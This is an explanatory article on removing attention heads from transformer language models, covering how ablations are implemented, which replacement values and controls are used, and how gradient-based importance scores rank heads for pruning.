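# Pruning attention heads to explain transformers, and whether single heads have separable roles

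## What is an attention head, and what can removing heads explain?

An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in each attention layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each head gathers information from some positions in a text and passes it to others. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 144 heads, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B has 672. In 2019 researchers began to prune heads, which means permanently removing a set of them from a trained model and measuring how much worse the model performs. Pruning can make a model smaller and faster, and it also provides a kind of explanation by identifying the heads the model depends on. Many researchers have gone further and assigned particular jobs to single heads, such as finding the object of a verb or the person a pronoun refers to. Whether the evidence supports these assignments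 depends on what a head is and what removing it measures.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total of the original vector and the layers' outputs the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream twice. First an attention sublayer moves information between positions, then a feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately.

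In the sentence "Maria called the plumber because she had a leak", an attention head at the position of "she" multiplies the vector there by a weight matrix to get a query. It also multiplies the vector at each position it can draw on by two other matrices to get that position's key and value. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, which is high when the two match. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values using these weights, and its share of the output projection maps the result back to the size of the residual stream.

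In symbols, with $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ and $d_k$ for the length of a query, head $h$ adds this to position $i$:

$$\mathrm{Att}_h(x)_i = W_O^h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, W_V^h x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}^h = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_i)\cdot(W_K^h x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head draws information from, and the value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so a picture of an attention pattern shows only the first.

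### Why one head can come out

Textbooks usually describe the end of an attention layer differently. The heads' results are short vectors $r^1, \dots, r^H$, often of 64 or 128 numbers each. The layer joins them end to end into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large matrix $W_O$. On this description the heads look thoroughly mixed. But the first block of columns in $W_O$ only ever multiplies the numbers from head 1, the next block only those from head 2, and so on. Cutting the matrix into these blocks gives

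$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ \vdots\\ r^H\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ \vdots\\ r^H\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h r^h .$$

This identity is exact. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes the layers of current decoder-only models, which predict text from left to right, in the same way, as the old residual stream plus one term per head.

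Removing a head is meaningful because the layer sums the heads' outputs. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) puts a gate $\xi_h$ in front of each term, so that the layer computes $\sum_h \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$. With every gate at 1, the model is unchanged. Setting one gate to 0 deletes that head's term and leaves the others in that layer unchanged. (Another option is to replace the term with an average value.) If the layer passed all the heads' results through a joint non-linear function before adding them to the stream, there would be no separate term to delete.

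The outputs of two heads in a layer add up, but the damage from removing both need not equal the sum of the damage from removing each. The feed-forward layer that follows is non-linear, and later heads compute their queries and keys from a residual stream that lacks the removed heads' output. Transformers also rescale the stream through layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues leave out of their simplified models, so removing one term changes the scale of all the others.

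Removing single heads is more complicated in newer architectures where heads share keys and values. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set, according to the model details in Dangal and Shakya (2026), *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. A gate can still remove any one of the 32 terms in the sum, but deleting a shared key and value matrix removes four heads at once.

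### Explaining one output, or a whole model

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a model's prediction for one input, from global explanations, which concern how the model works overall.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained a classifier to score film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gave 0.01 to a review containing the words "what a waste of time", with much of its attention on "waste". This suggested a local explanation, that "waste" produced the low score, but the score stayed at 0.01 when they substituted attention weights concentrated on "was". Their classifier was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, but people were interpreting transformer attention in the same way.

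Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights largely fail as explanations. Serrano and Smith (2019) found in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that the weights predict importance only noisily. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention offers an explanation of an output, though not the only possible one. The dispute is still open, and it is a large part of why researchers turned from reading attention patterns to changing the model and measuring what happens. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace this shift in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

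Dangal and Shakya applied that approach to more recent language models. They added a bias to the attention scores that favoured articles, prepositions and punctuation, and confirmed that attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent. Prediction did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. It seemed to get worse in Llama-3.2-3B, where they ran only two random seeds, and the effects in a fourth model roughly cancelled out. The bias acted on every head in every layer at once, so the result is evidence against treating average attention as a measure of importance, but it doesn't show what any single head does.

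Pruning gives the other kind of explanation, which covers a model's performance over a test set rather than any individual answer or translation. Michel and colleagues removed up to 40 percent of the heads in BERT, a Google model from 2018, without noticeably hurting its performance at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a translation model, they could remove about 20 percent.

Pruning therefore shows what a model needs, on average, over some dataset, but whether a head is needed depends on the rest of the model. If performance hardly changes without a head, Michel and colleagues describe the head as "redundant given the rest of the model". If two heads do the same job, removing either one barely affects performance, while removing both reduces it a lot. Kadem and Zheng raise this case against treating importance as a property of a single component.

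Averages also hide rare functions. For example, a head might matter only for ambiguous pronouns, which might decide the answer in 2 percent of test examples. If removing the head cuts accuracy on those examples by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Importance scores, which researchers use to rank heads for pruning, have the same weakness when they are averaged over a general dataset.

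We also can't tell from a fall in accuracy what the head computed. Accuracy would fall whether the head had carried a name from one position to another or supplied a nearly constant vector that later layers depend on.

### What would count as a separable role

Suppose someone claims that a certain head links pronouns to the people they refer to. For this role to be separable, the head should perform it specifically, exclusively and stably.

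A head's role is specific if removing the head harms little else. For example, removing a head specific to pronoun resolution should make pronoun resolution much worse but leave abilities such as verb agreement and general next-word prediction about the same. A head whose removal damages everything is important, but calling it the pronoun head would be misleading.

A head is exclusive if no other head performs the same function. If a second head supplies the same link, the function belongs to the pair. A head can have either property without the other. Two identical pronoun heads would each be specific but not exclusive, while a head that was the model's only source of three unrelated functions would be exclusive but not specific.

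A stable role is one the head keeps whatever other heads are present. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) contrasts two ways of defining a head's importance, which differ in whether the other heads can adapt. Studies that remove a head and hold all the others fixed have mostly found no strong connection between how interpretable a head looks and how much it matters. Studies that let the remaining heads adapt during pruning have found that those heads tend to be interpretable. Both findings can be true because further training may change what the remaining heads do. If so, the role someone identifies in a pruned model is partly a product of the pruning.

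### Position, grammar and meaning

Researchers also attribute different kinds of function to heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) sets explicit criteria for heads in translation models. It calls a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90 percent of the time. It calls a head syntactic if it picks out words in a given grammatical relation at least 10 percent more accurately than a rule that always chooses the most common offset for that relation.

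Comparing a head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset helps show whether the head's accuracy could come from position alone. In one English–Russian model, the best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the rule. For getting from a noun to its adjective, the figures were 74 and 72 percent. English adjectives usually stand right before their nouns, so a head that only attended to the previous word would appear to track this grammatical relation well.

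A semantic function is one tied to meaning, such as connecting "she" with "Maria". (Linguists use "semantic role" differently, to mean whether a noun is the doer or the receiver of an action.) None of the classes of heads that Voita and colleagues identified has a semantic function. Their third class, heads that attend to the rarest words in a sentence, depends on word frequency.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes one head in BERT whose strongest attention went from a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65 percent of the time. Picking the nearest earlier mention with the same main word scored 52 percent, and a simple rule-based system scored 69. On pronouns alone, the head scored 64 percent and word matching scored 47, so the head's accuracy did not come only from matching repeated words. But Clark and colleagues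 compared attention patterns with annotated text and did not remove the head, so their result does not show whether BERT relied on it.

Much of the evidence cited for "semantic" heads is about position or grammar, and second-hand accounts add to the confusion. Kadem and Zheng, for example, list coreference among BERT's syntactic roles. They also write that Voita and colleagues found positional heads to be among the least important, but the original paper ranks them among the most important and reports that they were among the last to be pruned. Readers may want to check which relation a study measured and which positional rule it used as a baseline.

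### How strong is the claim?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder: what goes together, what changes under an intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for a claim at one step is not enough to support a claim at the next. Claims about heads need a somewhat finer scale, shown here for the supposed pronoun head.

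| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head's largest weight usually falls on the right person | Whether the model uses the link |
| Decodability | A small classifier can recover the right person from the head's output | Whether later layers use that information |
| Intervention effect | Ablating the head makes the model's predictions worse | What the head contributed |
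| Task-specific effect | Ablation hurts pronoun resolution far more than comparable tasks | How the head does it, and whether other heads do it too |
| Mechanism | An account of what the head selects and writes correctly predicts the results of new interventions | Whether the account holds for other inputs |

Correlation and decodability both show only association, the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Decodability is also unreliable because the classifier may learn the task itself instead of extracting information the model already represents. Zhao and colleagues point to a partial remedy, checking that the classifier does much worse on an unrelated control task.

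Ablating a head tests its causal effect, though the result usually describes an average over a set of prompts. To call the effect task-specific, researchers need to know what an equally large disturbance would have done. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a demanding standard by pairing each test with a null intervention at the same site, using the same procedure.

A clean, specific effect may not establish a mechanism. For example, the intervention may activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions its causal claims required. They picked the papers by hand, so the count does not show how common the omission is, but the sample includes some of the field's best-known work.

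Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, get closer to the top of the scale than most. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. The best program's predictions for each head overlapped with the real pattern by 69 percent on average in GPT-2 and 79 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, though this is still correlational evidence. They then ran the models with the programs' patterns in place of the real ones. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best-matched, raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by as little as 16 percent on average. When they used programs from the wrong category instead, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

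That contrast is good evidence that the programs capture something the models use. The evidence is weaker for the heads that were easiest to match. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, substituting programs for heads worked no better than deleting the heads until about a quarter of them had been replaced or deleted, probably because those heads contributed little. The programs also replace only the attention pattern and leave each head's value and output matrices in place, so they explain where a head gets its information but not what it does with it.

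## How is one head removed without disturbing the others?

An attention layer adds up its heads' outputs, so removing one head means removing one term of a sum. Researchers have to find that term in the model's code, replace it, and measure how much the model's performance drops. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the results looking normal.

### Cutting before the output projection

In standard software, an attention layer multiplies the joined heads' results by the output projection before returning them. The projection mixes the heads, so each number in the returned vector (each channel) can contain a contribution from every head. Setting the first block of numbers to zero therefore removes the first head only if it is done before the projection, not on the returned vector.

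Suppose a layer has two heads, whose outputs are $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and a projection that turns them into two channels, $a + b$ and $a - b$. The intact output is (3, −1). Removing the first head means setting $a$ to 0 before the projection, which gives (2, −2). Zeroing the first channel after the projection gives (0, −1), which removes neither head because each channel combines the outputs of both.

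Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing research codebase and measured how much it matters. Huang made both the correct and the wrong cut for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and recorded the effects on a copying task. The correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.057, and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap in the top five. The wrong cut is therefore almost useless for identifying which heads matter. Huang audited only one codebase, so it's unclear how many published rankings have this fault.

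Changing the input to the projection can remove one head without disturbing the others. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces a head's slice of the joined vector immediately before the projection. The slice must also have the right width. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) avoids the common assumption that each head's width is the residual stream's width divided by the number of heads. In a model with a stream of 2,560 numbers and 32 heads, that division gives 80, so the slice would be wrong if each head actually had 128. To catch such errors, Huang's code automatically tests that only the requested slice changes and that undoing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

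### Zero, the mean, or another text's output

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero, which has the same effect as setting its gate to 0. Zeroing shows what happens when the head adds nothing, but in training the head always added something.

Suppose a head's output is a single number, and the head adds 10, 11 or 12 to the stream depending on the text. During training, the later layers adapted to values around 11. Zeroing the head removes both the small variation, which carries information about the text, and the large constant, which carries none. The later layers then receive a stream unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeroing too aggressive because the reduced models had to keep more components to perform well.

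Mean ablation would put in 11 every time. This keeps the constant part of the head's output and removes only the variation between texts, so it tests whether the model uses that variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) applied this to the first-layer heads of a small model, using means from 1,000 samples. The mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concludes that these heads' outputs don't depend much on their inputs. But the test shows only that the later layers make little use of the variation, and the outputs could still vary a lot.

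Replacing a head's output with its mean over a dataset also has problems. If every prompt contains two names, the mean keeps whatever the head adds in response to names in general, so the ablation doesn't remove that part of its function. The mean can also be a value the head never produces, as when a head adds −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones and its mean is near 0.

Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) did this by shifting outputs between inputs within batches of 25. This tests whether the head's output has to match the current text, but the replacement can introduce wrong information. If a head normally supplies "Maria" and the replacement comes from a text about Peter, the model may answer "Peter", and the measured damage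 then includes the effect of the wrong name as well as the loss of the right one. Resampling also changes the output more than mean ablation does, with an average squared change twice as large.

Researchers can choose the other text deliberately. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "John and Mary went to the store" and the same sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary". If swapping in a head's output from the second sentence has a large effect, the head probably carries information about that name. The method needs pairs of prompts that match almost word for word, which are hard or impossible to write for some abilities.

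Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that all these methods mix. One is deletion, the loss of information the head carried. The other they call spoofing, where the replacement value misleads or confuses the later layers. To keep spoofing small, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_h(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

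Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for text $x$, $M_h(x,a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. No replacement chosen independently of the text can have a lower average $\mathcal{L}$ than $a^*$, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and no constant has a lower average than $a^*$.

They tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply "John". For the median component among heads and feed-forward layers, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeroing, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. On this task, most of the harm from zeroing a typical component therefore did not come from lost information. But the best constant has to be optimised separately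 for each head and dataset, and because it is fitted to the task's own prompts, it can hide a head's contribution if most of those prompts share an answer.

The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with its mean seems to matter less for heads with very large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with means, and general performance fell by 1.0 percent with either method. I expect the two methods to disagree more on the many heads with small effects.

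### Blocking attention scores

Another family of methods leaves the head's output in place and changes what goes into it. In attention knockout, which *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) traces to work by Geva and colleagues in 2023, researchers cut the link between two positions. A common way is to set the link's score to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight becomes zero. The head still works at every other position. This tests whether the model needs to move information along that link.

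The softmax complicates the answer, because the remaining weights still have to add up to 1. If a head's weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, blocking the first position raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27, so the head now brings in three times as much from each of them. When researchers block a set of positions $R$, the intact output minus the new one, before the output projection, is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_j\,(v_j - \bar v)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} \alpha_j}$$

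where $\alpha_j$ is the original weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the value there and $\bar v$ is the head's original weighted average. Blocking a heavily attended position changes little if its value is close to that average. If the head puts nearly all its attention on the blocked positions, the denominator is close to zero, and positions that barely mattered before now determine the output. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, use a formula of the same form to estimate how much a model's prediction of a word depends on each head's attention to an image.

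*Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) compares this kind of deletion with swapping the weights of two positions after the softmax. The swap preserves their combined weight, so it doesn't spread attention over all the other positions.

Zeroing a head's output is a better way to remove it than blocking every position at once. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, a property that *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses in a proof, so equal scores give equal weights. With 100 positions, each would get 0.01. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, describe setting all of a head's scores to −1,000,000,000 and say that its attention weights then approach zero. Taken as written, the procedure makes the head average all positions evenly and add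 the result to the stream. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes zero ablation using scores of minus infinity, for which the softmax formula would divide zero by zero. The code may handle these cases more sensibly than the descriptions suggest.

### Freezing the attention patterns

Even a correct removal can change where later heads attend. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) controls for this with pattern-preserving ablation. Researchers run the intact model and record every attention pattern. They then run it again without the chosen head and force the other heads to reuse their recorded patterns. The removal can still change the values that later heads carry, but not the positions they attend to.

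Removing a head isolates its contribution most cleanly in models without feed-forward layers. In these models, apart from the effect of layer normalisation, removing a head subtracts every term that passes through it. In models with feed-forward layers, removing a head can shift the input to the feed-forward neurons enough to break them, even if the head had no meaningful role.

Freezing attention patterns also makes heads that direct other heads' attention look less important than they are. An induction head, for example, continues repeated sequences. If "Aunt Sally" appears earlier in a text, then at a second "Aunt" the induction head attends to "Sally" and makes it more likely to be the next word. It can find "Sally" only because an earlier head has added information at that position about the preceding word, "Aunt". If researchers freeze the patterns, the induction head still attends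 to "Sally" after they remove the earlier head, so the measured effect of the removal is too small.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, intervened on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop it from completing a sentence like this one. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that without freezing, later heads compensate, a form of self-repair. Freezing doesn't always make a large difference, however. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results with and without it.

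### When accuracy can't show the damage

For the main experiment, Huang zeroed heads with the correct cut. GPT-2 small read four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. It got 199 of 200 examples right. On the comparison task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, it got none right.

Accuracy is useless for measuring damage on the addition task because it is already 0.0 percent. On copying, accuracy is 99.5 percent and can fall, but only when another word becomes more probable than the right one, so it misses smaller losses of confidence. Huang therefore measured the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, which can rise or fall on both tasks. In units called nats, the average was −0.83 for copying, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44, and −7.44 for addition, or about 0.0006.

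Continuous measures can also mislead. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning, the model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. This is probably because the removals made ordinary prediction worse, leaving more words that earlier text could help predict.

### Comparing with random heads

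Huang used half of the copying examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half so that lucky choices wouldn't inflate the result. Removing these heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for 1,000 randomly drawn sets of five heads, and 0.051 nats for another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. None of the 2,000 sets had an average drop as large as that of the chosen heads.

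These heads matter for copying, but they may matter for every task. To test for specificity, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. Removing the five heads hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than addition, which means it also hurt addition by about 0.27 nats. Roughly 8 percent of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). That run confirmed the overall effect on copying, but not that the effect was specific to copying.

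Specificity did hold in DistilGPT2. Removing the top five heads there worsened copying by 0.586 nats, against 0.080 for random heads, and the difference between tasks was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). This is limited evidence about what the heads do. In GPT-2 small, three of the top five were in the first layer, where no head can be an induction head because induction heads need information from an earlier head. Addition is also a weak comparison task, since neither model could do it. Huang tried no other comparison task and used zero as the only replacement, and both models are small and from the same family.

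Random controls matter just as much in larger models. When Patel and colleagues masked 25 random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on maths problems in four languages fell by 8.7 points on average and by 20.8 points in Swahili. Without that control, a 20-point drop in Swahili after masking heads thought to have a special role would look like strong evidence that they do.

The number of control sets also limits what researchers can conclude. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) first compared sets of 100 heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B with 20 random sets, some matched by layer and some also by how much the heads attended to images. With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The control sets also varied widely in their effects, so the study repeated two of its tests with 250 layer-matched sets, which lowered the minimum p-value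 to about 0.004.

Sometimes a group of heads is too large to have a good control. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. In 17 layers, the group included more than half of the heads, leaving too few others to match them. The layer-matched control therefore had to include 222 heads from the group itself, and removing the control destroyed 90.5 percent of the ability under test.

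### When heads share keys and values

In most current large models, several query heads share each set of keys and values, so it's less obvious what counts as one head. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* treats the query head as the unit and removes it through its own block of the output projection. The shared keys and values stay in place, so the other heads in the group still produce the same output.

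Changing the shared weights affects the whole group, and pruning often removes whole groups. For example, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a set of keys and values together with all of its query heads. If the model still performs well, it can do without the group, but poor performance doesn't show which of the query heads mattered.

Sharing also affects the choice of controls. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) trained selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and compared them with other heads that received similar amounts of attention. The comparison heads were spread over more key-value groups, so training them changed 1.96 to 2.75 million parameters, compared with 1.68 million for the selected heads. A fair comparison would match the number of key-value groups as well as query heads.

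## How are heads scored and pruned in order of importance?

Researchers can't find the best set of heads to prune by trying every possible set. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each of the 144 heads can be kept or removed, which gives $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. Researchers therefore give each head an importance score and remove the lowest-scoring heads first.

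### Masking one head at a time

The simplest score is the performance a model loses when one head's gate is 0 and all the others are 1. For BERT this takes 145 test runs, one per head and one for the intact model.

Michel and colleagues scored heads this way in an English–French translation model. The model has three kinds of attention, each with 6 layers of 16 heads: one in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, one in the decoder, which writes the translation, and one that lets the decoder draw on the encoder. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures how closely translations match a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing a single head changed BLEU significantly (p < 0.01) for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and four of those removals improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests at that threshold.

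Michel and colleagues also cut single layers down to their best head. In BERT, this never lowered accuracy by more than 0.96 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Many layers of the translation model also worked with one head, but cutting the last encoder–decoder layer lowered BLEU by 13.56 points. These figures somewhat understate the damage, because the same test set was used to pick the best head and to measure the effect. With separate test sets, cutting a layer changed BLEU significantly for half of the translation model's 18 layers, and the drop for the last encoder–decoder layer was 18.89 points. Each test cut only one layer, so the results don't mean that a whole model could run on one head per layer.

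The effects of removing single heads partly carried over to other kinds of text. In both models, the effect of removing a head on the original test set correlated above 0.5 with its effect on an out-of-domain set (for translation, Reddit comments instead of news). Michel and colleagues took this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and each comparison stayed within one task. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) compared tasks, using a score based on gradients. The important heads in BERT were similar across three datasets about whether two sentences agree in meaning, but different for judging whether a film review is positive.

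Many heads in more recent models can also be removed one at a time with little effect. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing heads that gave most of their attention to the token marking the start of the text made almost no difference. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to gather may put them on a token that carries little information. Sok and colleagues then scored heads by how much attention they gave the start token and pruned those that gave the most. At a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 64.8 to 64.1 percent.

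Masking scores can also be unstable. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, measured how much masking each head raised the loss of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on several hundred reasoning problems. (The loss is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability.) Masking some heads caused enormous losses on a few problems, so the ranking depended on which problems were in the sample. Sheth and colleagues therefore split the problems into three or five groups, averaged within each group and took the median of those averages. This gives a steadier ranking but can hide a head that matters for a rare kind of problem.

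### A score from the gradient

Masking needs a separate run for every head. Michel and colleagues' main score needs only one forward and one backward pass per example for all the heads together. The backward pass is the part of training that works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each quantity inside the model. The score is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

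where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, $\xi_h$ is the head's gate, and all the gates are at 1. The derivative is the slope of the loss at that point. Michel and colleagues use it to estimate what would happen if the gate went all the way to 0:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h=0) \approx \mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h=1) - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

If the loss is 2.0 and the derivative is −0.3, for example, the estimated loss without the head is 2.3.

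The same score has a second form that is easier to interpret. The layer's output is the sum $u = \sum_h \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, so a small change in $\xi_h$ moves $u$ in the direction of $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u}$$

When the gate is 1, adding a small vector to the head's output changes $u$ by exactly that vector, so the gradient with respect to $u$ is also the gradient with respect to $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$. This gives

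$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

For each text, the method sums the inner products over all positions and then takes the absolute value. A head scores highly if its output is large and points in a direction that strongly raises or lowers the loss.

Suppose a head's output is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.2). The inner product is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, so removing the head should lower the loss by about 0.4. On a second example with the same output but a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2), the inner product is −0.4, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.4. The signed mean of the two inner products is 0, which would make the head look irrelevant, but the mean of their absolute values is 0.4.

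We should expect this cancellation in a trained model, because if making a head's output slightly larger or smaller lowered the average loss, training would already have adjusted its weights that way. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues made this point in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), when they derived the same kind of score for image-recognition networks. If the signed values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. The gradient score therefore largely measures how much a head's influence varies between examples. A head that helps on half the examples and hurts equally on the other half gets a high score, even though removing it would leave the average loss about the same.

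### What a first-order score misses

A first-order score uses only the slope at the starting point, but the loss may curve as the gate goes from 1 to 0. Suppose that turning down a head's gate $\xi$ raises the loss by $2(1-\xi)^2$. The slope at $\xi = 1$ is zero, so the head's score is zero, but removing the head raises the loss by 2. Molchanov and colleagues left out the curvature term mainly because it takes a lot of computation. They also expected it to be small because of the activation function in their networks, but that reason may not apply to attention heads.

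Hao and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging gradients at 20 points between no attention and full attention. They scored BERT's heads on 200 examples and pruned all but 10 percent of the heads. The pruned model was about 60 percent accurate on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pruning with Michel and colleagues' score left it about 40 percent accurate, not much better than guessing among the three answers. The two methods performed similarly overall, so the slope alone seems good enough for moderate pruning.

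Michel and colleagues' gradient score and single-head masking both miss heads that back each other up. Say that two heads together raise the loss by $(1-\xi_1)(1-\xi_2)$. Removing either one costs nothing and removing both costs 1. With both gates at 1, both slopes are zero, and masking each head separately also gives zero, so either ranking would put both heads among the first to prune. Hao and colleagues' averaging can catch such a pair when both heads are in the same layer, because it turns down all of a layer's heads together. (Shapley values, which average a head's effect over many combinations of the other heads, are one attempt to deal with this.)

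### The pruning loop

Michel and colleagues turned the gradient scores into a pruning order as follows:

1. Compute $I_h$ for every head on the training data or a sample of it.
2. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer.
3. Rank the heads of all layers together, from lowest to highest.
4. Remove the lowest 10 percent and measure the model's performance, without any retraining.
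5. Remove the next 10 percent, measure again, and continue until no heads are left.

The second step, rescaling the scores within each layer, comes from Molchanov and colleagues, who found that raw scores differ in scale from layer to layer. Rescaling also removes any sign from the ranking that one layer matters less than another. Scores of 0.3 and 0.4 in one layer become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another.

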